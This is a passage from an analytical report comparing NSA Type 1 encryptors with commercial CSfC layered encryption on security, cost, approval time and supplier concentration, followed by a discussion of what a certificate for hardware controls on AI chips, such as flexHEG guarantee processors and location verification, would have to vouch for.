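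If AI triples the number of flaws that attackers find, the Type 1 encryptor's exposure triples to 270 days, but the commercial pair's joint exposure rises about ninefold, to 89 days. The pair still does better in this example, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of nine to a factor of three. Faster patching could restore that advantage. NSA could also use AI to remove four-fifths of the encryptor's flaws before certification, which would cut the encryptor's exposure from 270 days to 54. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 90-day wait.

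A close review of code stays useful longer when the code changes little. If reviewers remove most of the flaws from a small program and its developers rarely add to it, even attackers with better tools may find few flaws left. A commercial gateway gets new features with each release, so its reviewers have to keep looking for new mistakes.

The 2026 evidence supports both approaches. The FIRESTARTER attackers got in before owners installed the September 2025 fixes, which is a reason to patch quickly. Their implant then survived those fixes, which supports having less code where an implant can hide. Its survival also undermines the calculation above, because an intruder who stays in the outer gateway after a patch can wait for a flaw in the inner one. The two gateways therefore do not have to be vulnerable at the same time, and with the original figures, the period of danger could be closer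 to 60 days than 10. However, neither Cisco nor CISA attributes these attacks to AI.

The cryptographic evidence involves AI more directly and mostly favors fast updates. atsec notes that Anthropic's Claude weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. Even a very small, carefully examined encryptor would have to change its algorithm if that algorithm had a weakness like this one or those disclosed in December.

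The most promising compromise is probably to divide the device. A small part, which evaluators would examine closely, would store the keys, check updates and verify all the software that runs above it. The vendor could then patch the rest quickly. Secure Boot partly follows this idea, but the 2026 implant survived on devices that had it, so a signature check at start-up is not enough to show that a device has not been compromised.

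## Cost, time to approval and number of suppliers

A device with a small, closely examined core and quickly patched software around it would need a deep evaluation at the start and steady maintenance afterwards. It is hard to say what either would cost, because comparisons of Type 1 and CSfC often mix four different expenses:

- Development and certification, which somebody pays for once for each design.
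- The unit price, which the customer pays for each device.
- Integration, the work of fitting the device into a network, vehicle or storage system.
- Operation, which includes patches, keys, records, repairs and staff time until the device retires.

An agency that buys a few existing encryptors may never receive a bill for development, although development and certification may be most of the budget for a company designing a new one.

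### What the vendors claim

The usual claim is that CSfC takes months and costs a fraction as much as Type 1, which takes years and costs millions of dollars. An article in the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems and *Protecting top-secret data with NSA-approved COTS encryption* (Davis, 2019) make this claim in almost the same words. Davis is a product director at Curtiss-Wright, and both articles use the company's CSfC storage unit as their example. Neither article gives a price for either route or the dates of an actual project.

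The main counterclaim also comes from a vendor. In its one-page comparison, *High Assurance Encryption Secures Your Critical Missions* (2023), General Dynamics concedes that individual CSfC products are cheap but argues that the customer then has to pay for additional equipment and faces higher costs over the system's life, including regular maintenance and repeated registration. It says its own TACLANE encryptors have a "low total cost of ownership", again without figures.

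Both companies could be right, because they describe different costs. Davis compares developing a new Type 1 device with building a system from commercial products that have already passed their evaluations. General Dynamics compares the cost of owning the finished systems. An agency that needs a link between two offices can buy an existing Type 1 encryptor, so it would not be billed the "millions of dollars" that Davis cites for development.

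### Development and certification

According to Curtiss-Wright, a defense agency or NSA usually pays to develop a Type 1 storage encryptor, and later customers can buy the same model without paying for development. The cost per unit therefore depends heavily on how many customers buy the model.

Development of the Internet Private Line Interface (IPLI), a military network encryptor, began in 1981. The Defense Science Board (1985), a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, put its development funding at $6.0 million. That would add $60,000 to the cost of each unit if spread over 100 units, but only $600 if spread over 10,000.

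Commercial vendors pay for their own evaluations and can recover the cost from all their customers, including banks and universities, so an agency buying two gateways pays a very small part of it. But vendors pay again every few years to extend or replace their NIAP certificates. Curtiss-Wright describes a Type 1 certification as having a "virtually unlimited" life unless someone discovers a vulnerability. That advantage is currently smaller because many old encryptors will need new algorithms by 2030.

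### Unit prices and integration

Vendors' price lists are better evidence than their comparisons, because a customer can hold a company to a quoted price. The prices below come from Viasat's *KG-250X Product Family MSRP Price List*, *KG-250XS Product Family MSRP Price List* and *KG-255X Product Family MSRP Price List*, all undated. Viasat offers special pricing to some customers.

| Type 1 encryptor | Speed, both directions combined | List price | Warranty included |
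|---|---|---|---|
| KG-250XS, for soldiers on foot | Over 100 megabits per second | $8,900 | 3 years |
| KG-250X, the basic model | 200 megabits per second | $12,700 | 3 years |
| KG-250X-M, with rugged connectors | 200 megabits per second | $21,000 | 3 years |
| KG-255X, for faster links | 2 gigabits per second | $23,800 | 5 years |

An older flyer, General Dynamics' *TACLANE Encryptor (KG-175)*, offered a TACLANE-Micro for $6,950 to customers who traded in an earlier model, a saving of about $3,000, which implies an ordinary price of around $10,000. Both companies' prices are far below the millions of dollars usually claimed, so that figure must refer to development.

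Government budgets would be a more independent source, but their totals are hard to interpret. In the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit P-40, Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2013), the budget line for cryptographic equipment also pays for computer network defense, so dividing the total by the number of encryptors would give a misleading price.

Integration can cost as much as the device. Viasat charges $480 an hour for help at a customer's site in the continental United States, plus a $12,600 visit fee, which is almost the price of a KG-250X. It charges $660 an hour for network design. A customer with experienced staff may need neither service.

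The encryptor can also be a small part of a larger purchase. In a rugged storage system described by Curtiss-Wright, two Type 1 encryptors make up 19% of the cost, 22% of the weight and 24% of the power use. A commercial alternative could cost more than it saved if it required a redesign of the other parts.

### A worked example: seven years of a two-site link

This example compares the cost of linking the agency's two offices for seven years. Viasat's list prices supply the Type 1 equipment, warranty and provisioning costs, based on one KG-250X at each office. Every other figure is an assumption, including all those for CSfC:

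- Staff time costs $100 an hour.
- The CSfC link uses four gateways and two gray firewalls, at $4,000 each.
- Support for commercial equipment costs 15% of its purchase price each year.
- An agency's first CSfC link needs another $20,000 of equipment for certificates, management and monitoring. Its first Type 1 link needs $10,000 for a key-loading device and secure storage.
- Design, installation and paperwork take 20 hours for Type 1. They take 300 hours for a first CSfC link and 100 hours for an additional one.
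- Operating a first link takes 150 hours a year for Type 1 and 200 for CSfC. An additional link takes 40 and 60 hours.

| Cost over seven years | Type 1, first link | Type 1, additional link | CSfC, first link | CSfC, additional link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryptors and firewalls | $25,400 | $25,400 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Shared equipment | $10,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Warranty or vendor support | $7,744 | $7,744 | $46,200 | $25,200 |
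| Provisioning, design and installation | $4,640 | $4,640 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Operation | $105,000 | $28,000 | $140,000 | $42,000 |
| Total | $152,784 | $65,784 | $260,200 | $101,200 |

The commercial equipment is slightly cheaper to buy in this example, but CSfC costs more overall. Even if the vendors supplied and supported the gateways and firewalls for free, the first CSfC link would cost $211,000.

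However, the result depends mainly on the assumed hours. If an agency could run its first CSfC link in 40 hours a year, perhaps because its staff already managed similar gateways, the total would fall to $148,200, slightly less than for Type 1. A faster link would also narrow the gap, since two KG-255X encryptors cost $22,200 more than two KG-250Xs, while a $4,000 commercial gateway might already be fast enough. General Dynamics' argument about lifecycle costs is plausible for a small, isolated installation but weaker for an organization that can share staff and management equipment among dozens of links.

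### Time to approve a product

The usual claim that CSfC takes months and Type 1 takes years also confuses the time a vendor waits for NSA or NIAP to approve a product with the time a customer waits for a working installation, which may use products approved long ago.

In one paper, Curtiss-Wright estimates that Type 1 certification often takes 18 months or longer. It also cites a developer's estimate of 18 months to two years for development and certification together. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that a new Type 1 product commonly takes at least a year and a half. "Multiple years" may be a fair description for a difficult design, but it is less fair for every certification.

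There is no good public average for how long NIAP evaluations take either, but the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) gives dates for one case. The case concerns Ivanti's Connect Secure, which gives remote workers a VPN connection, and Policy Secure, which controls network access. The audit covered NIAP, not CSfC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 5–6, 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known flaws in the two products |
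| December 15, 2023 | The laboratory completes its evaluation reports |
| January 10, 2024 | Ivanti discloses two previously unknown flaws |
| January 31 to February 8, 2024 | Ivanti discloses three more |
| February 23, 2024 | NIAP certifies both products |

The certificates came ten weeks after the laboratory's reports and about four and a half months after its first search for flaws. The whole evaluation took longer, because the laboratory must have started work before the reports were ready and the vendor had to prepare. "A matter of months" therefore seems realistic for at least the later stages.

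The same case shows how a delay can leave the evidence out of date. The laboratory repeated its search on February 6 and did limited retesting, but Ivanti disclosed the fifth flaw two days later. NIAP officials told the auditors that they did not know about this flaw when they certified the products. NIAP has since agreed to run its own search before listing a product and to resolve any new flaws with the laboratory. This should make the certificates more reliable, but it could add weeks to an approval.

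The length of an evaluation is also hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluation covered. Ivanti sold Connect Secure as a VPN but had the laboratory test it only as a general network device, so the evaluation did not cover the VPN. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that this was unusual, since more than 97% of the products NIAP listed as VPNs had been tested against a VPN profile. In February 2025, NIAP began requiring vendors to choose a profile that covers a product's core feature.

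For CSfC, the vendor then has to get the product onto NSA's components list. NIAP validated drive-encryption software from Shift5, which supplies data systems for military vehicles, on October 31, 2025. Shift5 (2026) announced the CSfC listing on June 30, 2026. The listing came at most eight months after validation, since the company may have waited to announce it.

### Time to field an installation

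A customer that can use an existing Type 1 model doesn't have to wait for certification. Viasat tells customers to allow eight weeks for delivery when it provisions the KG-250X for them. The customer also needs a COMSEC account, trained staff and keys, but many military units already have these, so Type 1 may be the faster choice for them.

A CSfC customer can often buy its gateways within days, but it must then design, test and register the installation. The first time, those steps could easily take longer than the delivery of a certified encryptor.

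FedTech's *How the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified Program Continues to Evolve* (2023) attributes the program's delays mainly to policy rather than technology. It also mentions efforts by NSA and its trusted integrators to simplify registration and approval. One of those integrators is CDW•G, a technology reseller that has ties to the article and earns money by helping agencies through the process. Still, an integrator has little reason to exaggerate the delays to potential customers, so its admission is worth taking seriously.

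Davis's comparison is fair when no suitable Type 1 product exists, as with this year's smartphones. CSfC then has a much larger advantage, because certifying a special phone might take two years, whereas adding two layers of encryption to a phone already on the components list could take months.

### BLACKER and the cost of changing requirements

Three past projects help to show how much of the time and expense comes from close examination itself.

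BLACKER was a network encryptor designed to let military computers with data at different classification levels share one network. NSA's director managed the program, and a single contractor began work in July 1983. According to the Defense Science Board, the original plan was to develop nearly a dozen different devices at the same time. By the summer of 1984, the schedule was slipping almost daily.

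NSA then reduced the number of devices and moved the program from several of its groups into one office. It also settled the accreditation criteria, which suggests that the contractor had worked for its first year without fixed criteria. The new design used a single logical processor in the main device to make accreditation easier. NSA now expected production models in late 1987, more than four years after the contract.

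The IPLI's development also slipped by ten months in 1983, mainly because of problems with hardware suppliers and the need to clarify its security constraints. Software problems added three months in 1984. In both programs, some of the delay came from unclear requirements, which a better-prepared evaluator could have avoided. The rest looks like ordinary hardware and software trouble.

The prices moved in opposite directions from what one might expect. The IPLI's estimated unit price rose from $25,000 to between $45,000 and $60,000. BLACKER was the more ambitious device, with automatic key distribution and support for computers that handled several classification levels, but the estimate for it was only $6,000 to $8,000. The Defense Science Board noted that the IPLI's price assumed a small purchase, whereas the BLACKER estimate was for production quantities. Volume may therefore have mattered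 more than the depth of the examination. (BLACKER was not yet in production, so its price was only a forecast. In 2026 money it would be very roughly $18,000 to $25,000, more than Viasat's list price for a KG-250X.)

Approval also did not guarantee supply. In October 1983, the two manufacturers of the KG-84, another military encryptor, were making far too few. NSA needed large transfers of money to expand the manufacturers' factories, and the shortage eased only in the fourth or fifth year of production. The Board warned that it might likewise take three to five years after 1988 to produce enough BLACKER devices to make much difference.

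### The STU-III and competition between makers

The STU-III was a secure desk telephone that NSA introduced in the late 1980s. AT&T, Motorola and RCA all made versions of it, and users could make secure calls between them. The companies could therefore compete for each order, and an office could switch suppliers without replacing every telephone.

The STU-III secure telephone was well suited to production by three competing companies because thousands of offices needed almost the same thing. NSA could spread the work on the common design over many units, although it still had to examine each company's version separately. The STU-III shows that NSA certification can coexist with competition and volume production. Measuring how much the competition saved would require comparing the companies' prices with the cost of certifying three versions instead of one.

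### Tokeneer and the cost of careful software

Tokeneer was a more controlled experiment. NSA hired Praxis, a British engineering company, to write the software for a station that checks people's identities before they enter a secure area. NSA wanted to know whether a company could produce highly reliable software at a reasonable cost.

The engineers first wrote the requirements in a mathematical notation. They then programmed the system in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that lets software tools prove certain properties of the code. They aimed for level 5 of the Common Criteria's seven assurance levels.

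Praxis Critical Systems' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004) describes a one-year project with nine months of development. Three people from Praxis, three from NSA and two independent testers worked on it part-time. AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code in the core system | 9,939 lines |
| Effort | 260 person-days |
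| Output over the whole project | 38 lines a day |
| Output during the coding phase | 203 lines a day |
| Defects found since delivery | 4 |

At an assumed $1,500 a day, 260 person-days would cost $390,000. The two output figures imply that coding took about 49 of those days, or 19%. Most of the work went into deciding exactly what the program should do, designing it and checking it.

Four defects in 9,939 lines is about 0.4 per thousand lines. In 2004, Praxis reported no defects in the code and two in the user manual, and Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) also reported none. The count of four came later, which shows why a claim of zero defects should always include a date.

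Spinellis points out in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* that the program contains a lot of repetition. Changing the name of one log file, for instance, would require edits in 17 places. Repeated lines inflate the productivity figure, which measures output per day, and make later changes riskier.

The 260 days also appear to cover only the three Praxis engineers. NSA's staff and the independent testers would add to the cost, and a Type 1 evaluation would add much more. The project simulated the door, the card reader and the other equipment, so nobody had to examine a tamper-resistant housing, measure radio emissions or inspect a factory. Tokeneer is good evidence that a small program with stable requirements can be careful and affordable, but it provides little evidence about the cost of certifying hardware.

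The Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK), a larger project than Tokeneer, took much longer. It aimed to meet or exceed the top rating in the government's older scheme for secure computers, and it took seven years to get from a research project to a product that filtered e-mail between networks (Smith, 2001, *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*). Some of that time went into research rather than assurance, so LOCK does not show that careful evaluation takes seven years. But it suggests that Tokeneer was quick partly because its job was small and well defined.

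### The makers of Type 1 equipment

Curtiss-Wright names three companies that publicly offer Type 1 products for stored data: General Dynamics, Viasat and L3Harris. It warns that there may be others that do not advertise. General Dynamics and Viasat also sell HAIPE network encryptors. General Dynamics' *TACLANE-Micro (KG-175D) Encryptor* describes that model as the most widely deployed HAIPE encryptor.

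The companies sell few devices by the standards of commercial electronics. According to Viasat's *Major Milestone* (2025), the company delivered its 100,000th high-assurance encryption device by January 2025, after more than 25 years, an average of fewer than 4,000 a year across all its models. Low volumes spread the cost of a new design over fewer units and make the market less attractive to new companies.

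Export rules also limit the market. Curtiss-Wright says the United States may allow exports of Type 1 storage encryptors to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but even allies such as Japan, France and Germany may not get them. A company that builds one into an aircraft could therefore lose foreign sales of the whole aircraft.

The common HAIPE specification gives buyers some protection, as interoperability did with the STU-III. An agency with TACLANEs can buy its next encryptors from Viasat and keep using the old ones. If one company left the market, the agency would have fewer choices but would not have to rebuild its network immediately.

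Only NSA can certify a Type 1 device, while commercial vendors can choose among nine evaluation laboratories. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) counts more than 250 evaluated products in over 1,000 configurations. Most are not approved for CSfC, but the figures show how much more work a public scheme with several laboratories can handle.

### The makers of CSfC products

In September 2026, NSA's components list contained products from 30 differently named vendors, about ten times the number of known Type 1 makers. However, a customer needs particular kinds of products, and some kinds have very few makers.

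| Category | Vendor names on the list |
|---|---|
| Traffic-filtering firewalls | 8 |
| Software drive encryption | 8 |
| VPN gateways | 7 |
| MACsec devices | 6 |
| Hardware drive encryption | 6 |
| Intrusion prevention systems | 5 |
| Certificate authorities | 3 |
| Mobile devices | 3 |
| VPN clients for individual devices | 2 |
| Wireless access systems | 1 |
| File encryption | 1 |
| Mobile device management | 1 |
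| Internet telephony applications | 1 |
| Servers protected by TLS, the encryption that secures websites | 1 |
| Applications that use TLS | 1 |

Nine more categories were empty, including web browsers, e-mail clients, authentication servers and wireless intrusion detection. An empty category matters only if a customer's design needs that kind of product, in which case the customer may have to change the design or ask NSA for a deviation.

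Cisco was the only listed maker of wireless access systems. A customer building classified Wi-Fi would therefore normally use Cisco for the wireless layer and another company's VPN gateway for the second layer. If NSA removed Cisco's wireless products because of a serious flaw, new installations would have no listed replacement.

Even the larger categories offer less choice than they appear to in the table. Cisco accounts for 15 of the 24 VPN gateway entries, and one laboratory, Gossamer, tested 14 of the 24. In hardware drive encryption, NSA divides the job into checking the user's password and encrypting the data. Seagate's listed product does only the encryption and NetApp's do only the password check, so four of the six makers can supply a complete hardware layer on their own. Some VPN gateways are also specialized. Persistent Systems, for example, makes mobile radios for troops and vehicles,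 which would be poorly suited to a data center.

### How one merger changes the available pairs

A CSfC customer chooses pairs, so a merger can remove a combination without removing any products. The seven vendor names under VPN gateways allow 21 pairs of different vendors:

7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21

Two of those names, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper, have been one manufacturer since HPE bought Juniper in July 2025. Unless HPE can show NSA that the two products are sufficiently independent, a customer cannot use an HPE gateway in one layer and a Juniper gateway in the other, which leaves 20 pairs. If HPE later moved both product lines to the same software, there would effectively be six sources and only 15 pairs.

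Closing the purchase did not change the code in either gateway, but the case for extra scrutiny grows over time because the combined company may merge its development teams, suppliers and software-signing systems.

The merger also reduces competition. A customer can still pair Cisco with either HPE or Juniper, but can no longer use a quote from one to get a lower price from the other. In effect, six companies now compete to sell VPN gateways for CSfC, and each installation must normally use products from two of them.

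The components list is not fully up to date. Its MACsec section lists HPE as the vendor of the QFX5120 switch, which NIAP validated in April 2026, and Juniper as the vendor of the older EX4100 switches. Both run Juniper's Junos operating system. A customer who looked only at the vendor names could choose these two for separate layers, believing they came from different manufacturers. Checking the choice against NSA's separate requirement on operating systems should reveal the mistake.

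## What a certificate for AI chip controls would have to vouch for

NSA and its vendors agree on what an encryptor is for, so an evaluator can start by checking whether it works. Before anyone could certify a control on AI chips, the parties would still have to agree on what it is meant to guarantee and who needs to believe that guarantee.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

ARIA, a British research funder, commissioned a three-part study of a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a secure enclosure together with a guarantee processor. When the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secret keys inside. It may also disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor,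 a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world, encrypts outgoing data and signs statements about what the chip has done.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 of these chips and has agreed to get a license before any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation. The guarantee processors would add up the computation across the chips and sign a statement that the total stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or the exact total. They could also stop an unlicensed run that reached the limit.

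Depending on the arrangement, the power to change the rules might belong to the chip's owner, a regulator, or a group of governments that needs a minimum number of members to agree. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months, which would keep old flaws and rules from remaining in place.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare ways to build the device. Putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip itself would be the most secure, but they estimate that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass between the manufacturer starting work and the new chips displacing the old ones in frontier AI development. If the manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, the new chips would displace the old ones between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Their target was large-scale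 deployment by 2027, so they also consider parts that a third party could add to existing servers, such as a replacement network card. They mention a prototype of a small part of the full design, which measures a chip's power use.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The controls closest to everyday use are much simpler and mostly concern location. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It infers their location from server data and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification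 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research center CSET that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

A chip's response time can show that it is near a known server because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond, it is at most about 100 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but to make a distant chip look close, the owner would have to copy its secret key to a computer near the server and let that computer answer.

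The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips outside the United States. The original bill, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a looser version in March 2026, a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a year and accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. The department could therefore implement the law without requiring any new hardware. Rehman, who has no legal background, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory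 until about four years after enactment.

The bill was not yet law on December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia representatives telling him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking.

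### The owner as the adversary

An adversary gets hold of an encryptor only if its owner loses it, but the party most likely to attack a controlled AI chip has the chip for its whole working life. That party supplies the power, cooling and network connection, hires the guards, and can buy spare units to practice on. It also has years to work on an attack. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches.

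If inspectors visit, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may deter owners who would cheat only if they expected nobody to notice. It would not stop a government that had decided to leave a treaty and no longer cared who knew. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker can get around the rules.

A useful certificate would estimate the cost of the first break and the cost of repeating it, as well as whether an attack is possible. If an attack takes $50 million to develop and then $1,000 per chip, breaking 1,000 chips costs $51,000 each, which may be more than they are worth. Breaking 100,000 chips costs only $1,500 each. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

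### Claim 1: all traffic passes through the guarantee processor

An evaluator could test this claim by listing every wire that leaves the enclosure, including debugging connectors and power cables, and tracing each one on the circuit drawings. A simpler supporting test is to switch off the guarantee processor and check that the AI chip sends no signals on any of those wires.

The claim is easiest to support for what Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, where the guarantee processor sits on the only data path into the chip. A replacement network card would cover less, because AI chips in the same rack usually exchange data over separate, faster links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. The card would monitor data leaving a 72-chip rack but could miss a training run that stayed inside it. Its certificate would have to exclude traffic within the rack unless the card could also read the chips' memory, and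 a skilled owner might be able to falsify those readings.

A thief could also avoid the control by diverting bare chips before anyone fitted the guarantee processors, so the evaluator would have to compare the factory's count of AI chips with its count of finished devices.

### Claim 2: nobody can bypass the rules or change them without authority

Evaluators would try to load unsigned updates, genuine but outdated updates, and updates missing one required approval. They would also attack the signature check. In a voltage glitch, an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply just as the processor checks a signature, which can make the processor accept a false signature. Designers often defend against this by having the processor repeat the check several times.

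Legitimate updates are a subtler problem because Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the rules for approving later ones. Suppose three of five governments must approve any change to the training limit, but one regulator can approve minor repairs. If a "repair" could reduce the required approvals from three to one, that regulator could then change the limit alone. Testing updates individually would not reveal this problem, so the evaluator would need to show that no permitted sequence of updates could give one regulator that power.

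Testing the enclosure would destroy many units, since the laboratory would have to drill, cut, heat and irradiate them. The laboratory would also have to measure the false-alarm rate. If the enclosure permanently disables a chip whenever it detects tampering, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year at an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Claim 3: keys stay secret

Anyone who extracts a device's private key can sign false statements in its name. Evaluators would test whether the device's timing or power use reveals the key, and try to read the key directly with fine probes or lasers. Laboratories already have experience with similar hardware. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held level 4, the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standards. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

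An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure needs air holes, liquid pipes or a thin wall that conducts heat, and an attacker may be able to exploit any of these.

One compromised device could also expose others. In the proposed protocol, each device encrypts everything it sends with a single key and shares that key with all its approved recipients. This saves work when one chip sends the same data to many. But a chip that receives data from 1,000 others holds 1,000 of their keys, so an attacker who broke into it could read or forge transmissions from all of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally add a signature made with their private key, which would help recipients detect forgeries. An evaluator would therefore need to test a whole cluster as well as a single device.

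### Claim 4: reports are true

A valid signature shows which device issued a report, but the report can still be wrong if the guarantee processor received false measurements. Evaluators would run training jobs of known size, compare the reports with the actual sizes, and then design jobs to fool the device. Separate measurements of power use, memory and network traffic would make false reports harder to produce because the owner would have to falsify all of them consistently.

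The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck one of the 192 processing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked 1 in 192 operations at random, its chance of missing n false ones would be:

P(miss) = (191/192)ⁿ

The chance that sampling misses every false operation is about 59% if there are 100 of them and 0.5% if there are 1,000. Sampling would be good at catching large-scale cheating but would usually miss a single false result.

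A report that "these 10,000 chips stayed below the limit" could be true even if the company did only half of the model's training on them and the rest elsewhere. To support a claim about the whole model, the chips would have to record where the model came from before it reached them.

### Claim 5: there is no hidden access

No number of successful tests can prove that a backdoor does not exist. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. If 1% of the chips contained an altered circuit, scanning 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the manufacturer altered only 1 chip in 100,000, perhaps for a single customer, the same number of scans would have about a 0.3% chance.

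Another option is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and follow the majority. Two uncompromised processors could then outvote a compromised one, unless all three manufacturers had bought the same compromised part. A single compromised processor might still sabotage the chip's work.

Publishing the guarantee processor's design does not reveal the design of the AI chip beside it. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors each, one of which has full access to the chip. The guarantee processor could block obvious outside commands to that control processor, but a command disguised as ordinary training data might get through. A certificate limited to the guarantee processor would not cover that risk.

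### The relying parties and the H20 dispute

The people who rely on the certificate would worry about different attackers.

| Relying party | Main worry | Claims that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Thieves, and anyone who can change the rules | Secret keys, no hidden access |
| Regulator | The owner | Complete traffic, no bypass, true reports |
| Foreign government whose companies buy the chips | The manufacturer and its government | No hidden access, no unauthorized changes |
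| Foreign government in a treaty | The other country's chip owners and government | No bypass, true reports |

A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how hard it can be to satisfy a foreign government. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and statements by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It did not publish technical evidence. Nvidia denied the allegation, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

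Nvidia could not settle the matter with a denial, and it had strong commercial reasons not to publish its chip designs. An NSA certificate would probably have increased the suspicion because the agency also collects foreign intelligence. A certificate from a Chinese laboratory might have reassured the Chinese government, but the US government would have given it little weight.

The two governments might also disagree about a control that worked exactly as documented. The power to stop a chip by refusing a license could be the whole purpose of the device for an American regulator, while a Chinese buyer might call it a backdoor. The flexHEG design addresses part of this worry by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can destroy a chip remotely. But whoever controls the licenses or compulsory updates could still make the chip stop working.

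### More devices and much faster links

Viasat has delivered an average of about 4,000 encryptors a year. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in roughly their first four quarters. Each Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon, which Nvidia sometimes counts as separate GPUs, so the number of packages may have been nearer 3 million. On these figures, Nvidia ships between 750 and 1,500 times as many devices a year as Viasat. At the lower rate, Nvidia would ship as many devices in 12 days as Viasat has delivered to date.

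The cost of evaluating a chip design is spread across every unit made, but the work of inspecting individual units grows with volume. For 3 million chips, a $100 million design evaluation would add about $33 per chip, while a one-hour inspection of each chip would occupy 1,500 inspectors for a year.

The difference in speed is also large. The table compares AI hardware with the KG-142, a Type 1 encryptor that Viasat rates at up to 200 gigabits per second. The Blackwell and Rubin rows use Nvidia's published specifications.

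| Link | Gigabits per second | Multiple of the KG-142 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern network card | 800 | 4 |
| H100 chip, NVLink | 7,200 | 36 |
| Blackwell chip, NVLink | 14,400 | 72 |
| Rubin chip, NVLink | 28,800 | 144 |

(The companies may count two-way traffic differently, which could change these ratios by a factor of two.)

Nobody would attach 72 separate encryptors to a chip, so the device would need its own encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations. For all the NVLink traffic of an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, this gives:

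(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

Encryption would therefore need about 3.4% of the chip's computing power, or dedicated circuits that do the same work. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that developers might accept a 1–2% cost increase in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it.

A larger enclosure around a whole rack would reduce the amount of traffic that needs encryption, because the NVLink traffic would stay inside and only the much slower network traffic would leave. But technicians could not open the enclosure for repairs without weakening the evidence that nobody had tampered with it. If each chip had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, there would be only a 23% chance that all 72 survived. The rack would therefore need spare chips, and its software would have to work around the failed ones.

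### Who could issue the certificate

NSA's authority covers national security systems, which do not include most commercial data centers. Petrie and Aarne suggest a certification process similar to FIPS 140-3. Laboratories could reuse the FIPS 140-3 methods for testing keys and enclosures, but someone would have to write new requirements for counting computation, approving rule changes and finding data paths that bypass the guarantee processor.

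NIAP could write a protection profile for guarantee processors and have commercial laboratories test chips against it. Other members of the Common Criteria arrangement might then recognize the result, but China is not a member. The Commerce Department would have the most direct legal power over exported chips if the Chip Security Act passed, and it could ask exporters for independent test reports. A foreign buyer who feared American backdoors would have little reason to trust a certificate from either body.

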